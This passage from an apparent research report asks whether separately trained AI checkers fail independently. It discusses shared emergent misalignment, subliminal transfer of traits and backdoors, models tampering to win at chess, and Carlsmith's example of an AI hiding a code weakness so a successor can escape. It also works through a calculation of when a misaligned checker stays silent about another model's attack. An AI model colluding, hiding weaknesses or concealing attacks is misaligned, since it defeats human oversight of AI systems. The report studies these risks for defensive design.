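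The researchers looked for a run that had learned the financial data at least as well as another run but gave better-aligned answers to other questions. They found no meaningful case. The largest difference in alignment between two such runs shrank as they tested the models on more questions, which suggests that much of it was noise. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that were about equally misaligned. Either way, the result looks like low path dependence, although all the runs started from the same model.

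#### The same parts inside different models

Two studies of the models' inner workings suggest why the outcomes are so similar. Nadaf examined versions of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that had become misaligned after separate fine-tuning runs on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. A network represents its input as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a direction is a pattern of change in them. The misaligned versions shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical and chance would give about 0.11.

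Nadaf also found that, before any of this fine-tuning, the model already had a small group of related directions that correspond roughly to the difference between a reckless speaker and a cautious one. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen a character that the model could already represent, which would explain why different bad data lead to similar results. However, blocking the directions also prevented the model from learning the bad advice, and all the evidence comes from one model.

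Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, each on one of the same three subjects, and ranked 368 heads in each copy by how far each head moved the model towards misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

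Replacing each version's top five heads with the original ones reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When the researchers moved them from one version to another, the heads recovered on average between 59% and 119% of the effect of that version's own heads. These tests used only nine prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

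Fine-tuning data can affect the form misalignment takes. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned. Others gave harmful answers but called themselves aligned AI systems. A developer therefore can't find the misaligned member of a set just by asking each model about itself.

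Given these results, two models that share a base will probably become misaligned in much the same way, through many of the same internal parts, if both learn from data with the same flaw. A model from a separate pretraining run might represent the reckless character differently, but none of these experiments compared such runs of the same recipe. In most of them, researchers deliberately caused the misalignment with harmful data. Unintended goals that arise in ordinary training may be more sensitive to chance, as the colour preferences of the maze agents were.

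### Traits that pass between models

Two models that start out different can become more alike if one learns from the other's outputs. Developers often train models on text from other models, and they can first filter out anything that looks harmful. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that filtering may not be enough, because a trait can pass from one model to another through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

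*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student outputs "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

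Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that the teacher and student share at the start. In a simplified version of their argument, both begin with weights *w*₀, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

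η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where η is a small positive number. The dot product of this change with the teacher's own change is

Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖².

This can't be negative, so the student's weights never move against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore also bring the student closer to the teacher's animal preferences. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because the outputs then differ for many other reasons and the same weight may have a different function in each model.

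#### How much a separate run protects

Early experiments found no transfer between different base models. Later ones show that a shared starting point strengthens transfer but isn't necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small Pythia models, the students, on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students named the animal with higher probability than any control did, and by how much their probability exceeded that of their own matched control.

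| What the teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither, as in a separate-run pair | 19% | 0.8 points |

A separate pretraining run therefore removed most of the effect in these models. The starting weights mattered here, although sharing them had made no detectable difference to the jailbreak results of Chang and colleagues. The protection was weaker in a second family, OLMo. Among students that shared the teacher's base model, 86% exceeded every control, and the median increase was 9.6 points. Among students with different starting weights but the same pretraining text, 48% exceeded every control, and the median increase was 3.4 points.

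Models from different companies can also transmit traits to each other through numbers, but usually much less strongly. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated one million number lists. After training on them, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Ordinary text seems to carry traits between model families more readily than numbers do, perhaps because it can convey more meaning.

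A separate run also gives less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the tokens the teacher chooses. Tang and colleagues tested a version in which the student writes text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position. Preferences passed between models from different pretraining runs, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. The method also worked in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, some from different families. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, so a checker from another run may still pick up another model's traits.

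Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended strongly on how many weights LoRA added and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or disappeared when they changed the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small Pythia model after training all of its weights, so LoRA can't be the whole cause.

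#### From favourite animals to cheating

Traits more serious than a taste in animals can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a Qwen teacher cheat at a chess game that it could win only by tampering, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students with the same base model learned only from the teacher's probabilities as it wrote lists of numbers. They then tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not learned to cheat.

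The team also transferred a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on numbers, did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for others. If one checker passed a backdoor to another, the same trigger could make both fail, and tests without it would not detect the problem.

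The base model mattered in this study too. Training on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised another Qwen model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron model, from a different developer, reached only 9.5% after similar training, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Subliminal learning is one way that misalignment could pass from one generation of AI to the next, as Hubinger worries. It could also make checkers that begin with different flaws more alike. If two copies of one base model repeatedly train on each other's outputs, traits can spread between them, and removing suspicious words from the data won't reliably prevent it. Training both on outputs from a third model could have the same effect. A developer who wants to keep two checkers different should therefore track where their training data came from and avoid training either one on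 the other's answers or output probabilities.

### Whether different goals prevent cooperation

If two misaligned models acquire different goals, each might have reason to expose the other, since it gains nothing from helping a rival succeed. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to take over alone. Such an AI might help a later, stronger AI if they shared the same goals. According to the article, this is unlikely if training draws the two AIs' goals at random from a wide distribution of goals consistent with good performance.

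If each possible goal *i* has probability *q*ᵢ, two separate draws give the same goal with probability

Σ *q*ᵢ².

With 100 equally likely goals, the chance that two models share a goal is 1%. But if one goal has a probability of 50% and many others share the rest, the chance is at least 25%. The claim therefore depends on how evenly training spreads probability across goals, as well as on how many goals are compatible with good performance. Hubinger expects training to favour certain goals, which is a reason to doubt that the spread is even. Many of the maze agents fell into two main groups, which also suggests an uneven spread.

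A reader commenting on the Redwood Research article suggested that misaligned AIs might reach similar values after thinking their goals through, even if they began with different ones. But identical training doesn't guarantee shared interests. Shah pointed out that even identical systems can come into conflict if each wants resources for itself. Hubinger accepted that AIs may have such preferences but thought that copies would cooperate well anyway.

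Redwood Research suggests changing major elements of training, such as the data, so that successive AIs are less likely to share goals. In the comments on *Making deals with early schemers*, one person proposed shuffling the data order each time, and another replied that this is basically a special case of changing the seed. Changing the seed would cost almost nothing for a developer who is already training a new model. It is unknown whether this would change a large language model's goals, and the experiments on emergent misalignment give little reason to rely on it.

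#### Deals between AIs

AIs with different goals might still cooperate by making deals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *Scheming AIs*, a report on AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later. In his example, an AI called GPT-6 hides a weakness in some code so that a future GPT-8 can use it to escape. GPT-6 does not expect to escape itself, and GPT-8 has different goals, but GPT-6 hopes GPT-8 will take power and reward it for the help.

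But GPT-8 could take the benefit and give nothing back. It may not even exist when GPT-6 has to decide, in which case the two can't negotiate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, has suggested that an AI might write a commitment into its own code that the other can check, or that each might predict the other's reasoning well enough to know that it will repay a favour. Carlsmith doubts that AIs only somewhat more capable than people could do either. To make a checkable commitment, for example, a neural network would have to change its own weights suitably, and the other AI would have to understand them. People would still hold most of the power at that stage, so the AIs might do better by cooperating with people.

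Carlsmith is more worried that AIs may favor one another without any deal because their values are similar. Models built by similar methods may have aims closer to one another's than to people's, and different fine-tuned versions of one base model may be especially alike. An AI could then prefer another AI's success to continued human control even if their goals differed. Carlsmith also allows that differences in training may make AIs' motivations diverge more than people's do.

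A simple calculation shows how different goals could matter without settling the question. Suppose a misaligned checker can either stay silent about another model's attack or report it. Getting everything it wants would be worth 1 to the checker. If the attack succeeds with probability *p* and would give the checker a share *s* of what it wants, silence is worth *ps*. If people would reward a report with something worth *r*, the checker does better by staying silent when

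*ps* > *r*.

Let *p* be 0.2 and *r* be 0.1. If both models have exactly the same goal, *s* is 1 and silence is worth 0.2, which is more than *r*, so the checker stays silent. If their goals differ but overlap, or if the checker expects modest compensation, *s* might be 0.3. Silence is then worth 0.06, which is less than *r*, so the checker reports the attack. With the same *s*, a more promising attack with a *p* of 0.5 would make silence worth 0.15, and the checker would stay silent again.

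People have an advantage in this competition because they can negotiate openly with a present-day AI, while an AI that wants to trade with a future successor can't reach an agreement with it in advance. This advantage is smaller when the two AIs are checkers running at the same time, because each may be able to read what the other writes.

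## Training models to disagree on the same data

Changing only the seed, the prompt or the fine-tuning run leaves it to chance whether the second model works differently from the first. Training can instead reward the second model for being different. This requires no new labels, but it does require extra unlabelled inputs, and a poor choice of inputs can make the difference useless.

### Why every seed may find the same shortcut

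Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that fits their training data, a tendency called simplicity bias. A feature is any property of the input that helps to predict the label, such as an object's colour or shape. If one feature is much simpler than the others, models trained from different seeds may all learn it.

The best-known evidence comes from Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces in the boundary a model needs to separate the classes with that feature alone. The simplest features need one piece, while a feature along which two classes alternate in five bands needs four.

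In one experiment, researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to identify the class. Networks with four well-known architectures learned the task perfectly. Their accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, but did not change when they shuffled the photographs. One of the same architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the networks did not use a feature they could have learned from.

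The bias persisted when the researchers changed the optimizer or added dropout, and when one simple feature competed with 249 complicated ones. It also persisted when the simple feature was less reliable. Some networks reached only about 95% accuracy with a noisy simple feature, although they could reach 100% once the researchers removed that feature.

Ensembles improved accuracy only when their networks relied on different features. In one dataset, the simplest feature allowed at most 75% accuracy, while several more complicated features predicted every label correctly. Every network relied on the simplest feature and made the same mistakes, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%. In another dataset, all the features were equally simple. Single networks again scored about 75%, this time because they had too few training examples, but different starting weights led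 them to different features. Combining five networks improved accuracy by about 15%, and combining ten by about 20%.

A new seed therefore helps when several features are about equally easy to learn, as red and green were for the maze agents. When one feature is clearly the easiest, the failure share is 1 on inputs where that feature misleads. Real tasks often fall between these two cases. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier evidence came from partly artificial data, in which features are easy to define. The paper gives a general definition and confirms the bias, but only for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than language models.

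### How to reward disagreement

Suppose a network has to tell two classes of object apart. In the labelled data, every object in class 1 is red and round, and every object in class 0 is blue and square. Colour is easier to learn, so every seed produces a model that uses colour. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT, a method that can make a second model use shape.

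1. Train the first model on the labelled data in the usual way.
2. Collect unlabelled inputs in which the features come apart, in this case red squares and blue circles.
3. Train the second model on the same labelled data, but add a penalty when it agrees with the first model on an unlabelled input.

The second model, *h*₂, minimises

Σ ℓ(*h*₂(*x*), *y*) + α Σ *A*(*u*).

The first sum covers the labelled examples, where ℓ is the ordinary loss for input *x* with label *y*. The second covers the unlabelled inputs *u*, and α sets the weight of the penalty. For two classes, the penalty is

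*A*(*u*) = −log(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the first and second models give to class 1. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the models would give different labels if each drew its label at random with these probabilities. If the first model is 90% sure that a red square belongs to class 1, the penalty is 1.71 when the second model is equally sure of this and 0.20 when it is 90% sure of class 0.

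| Object | Label | First model's answer | Second model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1, to fit the label |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0, to fit the label |
| Red square | None | 1 | 0, to disagree |
| Blue circle | None | 0 | 1, to disagree |

The second model's answers follow shape exactly. Pagliardini and colleagues proved that D-BAT produces this result in an idealised version of the example, where the unlabelled inputs cover the missing combinations evenly.

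If either colour or shape is the right feature, the two models can no longer both be wrong about red squares and blue circles. But using a second model can add false alarms. Suppose round objects are dangerous and all four kinds of object are equally common. Under the any-alarm rule, the pair catches every dangerous object but also flags the red squares, which are half of the harmless ones. To avoid these false alarms, the developer needs at least a few labels that show which model to trust.

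### Disagreement without a new feature

Two models can disagree while using the same feature. If the labelled objects have a white background and the unlabelled ones a grey background, the second model can use the first model's rule about object colour on white backgrounds and reverse it on grey ones. It then fits all the labels and disagrees with the first model on every unlabelled input without learning anything about shape. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling labelled inputs from unlabelled ones is easier than learning a different feature.

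DivDis, a method introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), uses a different measure of disagreement. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, and penalises the mutual information between the heads' answers on unlabelled inputs. Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Two heads that always gave opposite answers would therefore be penalised, because either answer would reveal the other.

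If all four kinds of object in the example are equally common among the unlabelled inputs, the mutual information between the colour model and its opposite is log 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two classes. It is zero between the colour model and the shape model, although those two disagree on only half of the objects. DivDis therefore favours the pair that uses different features.

In the last step of DivDis, the developer labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets most of them right. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, and in one experiment a single label was enough.

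D-BAT and DivDis need different unlabelled inputs. If the developer supplies only red squares and blue circles, the colour and shape models give opposite answers on every input. This is ideal for D-BAT, but DivDis penalises the pair as heavily as it would penalise a model and its exact opposite. If all four combinations of colour and shape are equally common, DivDis works well, but D-BAT also penalises the second model for agreeing with the first on red circles and blue squares, where both are right.

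This fits *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which found that such methods are highly sensitive to the mix of unlabelled inputs. They can do much worse outside a narrow range of mixes, and that range differs between methods. Training more models did not fix this in practice.

Suitable inputs may be hard to find for someone building a security filter, because nearly all recent user messages, the obvious source, are harmless. On these messages, D-BAT would push the second filter to flag harmless ones that the first correctly lets through. DivDis has an optional term that keeps the share of each label close to a figure the developer chooses. This should limit the false alarms, but the messages must still include some that contain the shortcut without the real danger, or the danger without the shortcut.

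### Results on unfamiliar images

These methods help most when a shortcut dominates the training data. The table compares accuracy on unfamiliar images after ordinary training and after D-BAT. The researchers trained two D-BAT models for each task and reported results for the one with the higher validation accuracy.

| Task | Unlabelled images from the same source as the test | Unlabelled images from another source |
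|---|---|---|
| Digits that each had their own colour in training | 12.3% to 90.2% | 27.1% to 90.1% |
| A digit joined to a photograph of a car or truck | 50.0% to 73.3% | 50.0% to 58.0% |
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% to 93.1% | 80.3% to 88.8% |
| Everyday objects in a new visual style | 50.4% to 51.1% | 51.7% to 51.7% |

The first two tasks are artificial. The tumour result is more encouraging because the shortcut arose in real data, and unlabelled images from yet another hospital still gave about two thirds of the gain. The method made almost no difference for everyday objects.

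Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with an ordinary ensemble of two networks on photographs of birds. In the training data, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. The ensemble scored 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose its better member raised this only to 36.0%, whereas DivDis scored 82.4%. The labels were useful only after training had produced a head that recognised the birds rather than the backgrounds.

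DivDis did less well on photographs of faces, scoring 55.0% on the worst group. An older method scored 81.1% when researchers tuned it with labels showing each image's group, but only 40.6% without the labels.

### A new training method compared with a new seed

A developer can also make models differ by giving them different training objectives, without directly rewarding disagreement. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared many such changes by pairing a standard ResNet-50 network, which had 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, with other models of similar accuracy. The table gives one example of each kind of change. The share of errors caught is calculated from the two models' accuracies and how often exactly one of them was right.

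| What differs in the second model | Images on which exactly one model is right | Share of the first model's errors that the second gets right | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 8.5% | About 17% | 77.3% |
| Objective, with the same images | 12.8% | About 25% | 78.4% |
| Architecture, with the same images | 14.7% | About 27% | 78.9% |
| Objective and data | 23.0% | About 47% | 83.4% |

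A new seed improved on the first model by 0.8 percentage points, a new objective by 1.9 points, and a new objective combined with new data by 6.9 points. SimCLR, the model with the new objective, learned to match altered copies of the same image before it learned the labels. ALIGN, the model with both changes, learned from a very large collection of images and their captions. These comparisons don't isolate a single cause, because a change of objective often came with changes to the architecture and settings.

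Pairing a network with a less accurate model can work better than pairing it with a copy trained from a new seed, if the less accurate model's training was different enough. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also paired the standard network with a version of CLIP, another model trained on captioned images, that scored only 63.3% alone. The pair reached about 78%, slightly more than the standard network and a copy trained from a new seed. Other versions of CLIP did better than the standard network on man-made objects but worse on nature, and each model tended to be more confident where it was right.

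### The cost in accuracy

Rewarding disagreement can also make an ensemble worse. Abe (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, examined nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers. In ensembles of large networks, encouraging diversity often hurt performance, and discouraging it often did no harm. Even when a method didn't weaken the individual members, pursuing diversity meant giving up better options, and Abe suggested combining more powerful models even if they are less diverse. A likely reason is that accurate models agree mostly because they are right, so forcing them to disagree on ordinary inputs creates new errors.

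D-BAT and DivDis reduce this problem by rewarding disagreement only on the unlabelled inputs. In Pagliardini and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four D-BAT models scored 91.2% on familiar classes, compared with 92% for an ordinary ensemble. But it was less overconfident on images from unfamiliar classes, giving most of its predictions a probability below 0.7, while the ordinary ensemble gave many a probability above 0.9. This difference could help a system that sends uncertain cases to a person.

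### Image classifiers trained for diversity and then attacked

An ensemble's accuracy on unfamiliar images doesn't show how well it will resist attacks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained three image classifiers together and rewarded them for giving probability to different wrong classes, while still letting them agree on the right one. The researchers expected attacks on one classifier to transfer less often to the others, and their tests supported this.

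The individual classifiers' average error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 8.5% to 9.5%, but the ensemble's error rate fell from 6.78% to 6.56%. Under one strong attack, the ensemble classified 48.4% of altered images correctly, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then attacked the same ensemble with methods chosen for it. Its accuracy fell from 48.4% to 0% under the same limit on the change to each pixel.

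Tramèr and colleagues also defeated two other ensembles. In one, each member learned a different way of dividing the classes into two groups, and accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The other combined networks that stored their numbers with different precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%. The attackers knew all the weights, so these results don't measure any protection from secrecy or random selection. They cautioned that some version of these techniques might still improve robustness, but said only a strong adaptive test could show it.

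Attacks on one of Pang and colleagues' three classifiers transferred less often to the others, but this didn't protect the ensemble from an attacker who targeted all of them together.

### Attempts with language models

Disagreement training may be harder to use with language models that share a base. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that later training cannot use features that a fixed pretrained network has already discarded. Penalizing agreement during light fine-tuning can therefore do little about a weakness that comes from the base model. The developer might have to introduce the penalty earlier, for instance in a late branch of pretraining.

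*POETS* (2026) made language models differ without directly rewarding disagreement. It trained several policies, each with its own small set of weights added to the last layer. For each policy, it counted every training example a random number of times, drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, so each policy's training skipped about 37% of the examples. These random counts were important for diversity, and adding more weights made the policies differ more.

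*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) describes a group of filters trained from Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta with 86 million weights. Each filter learns from a different kind of attack, such as jailbreaks that use role-play, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that a model reads. When a new kind of attack appears, the developer trains another filter without retraining the others. These filters could differ more usefully than filters trained with different seeds, since each specialises in one kind of attack, though they still share a base model.

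A developer with several such models can also adjust how much each one counts. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) describes a method that gives more weight to the members whose predictions match the labels on a few new inputs. DivDis keeps only the best head. Against an attacker, either approach could favour a model that did well on earlier attacks but fails on the next one.

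It is hard to find published tests in which an attacker adapts to an ensemble of language models trained to disagree. For now, the successful attacks on the image ensembles are the best available evidence.
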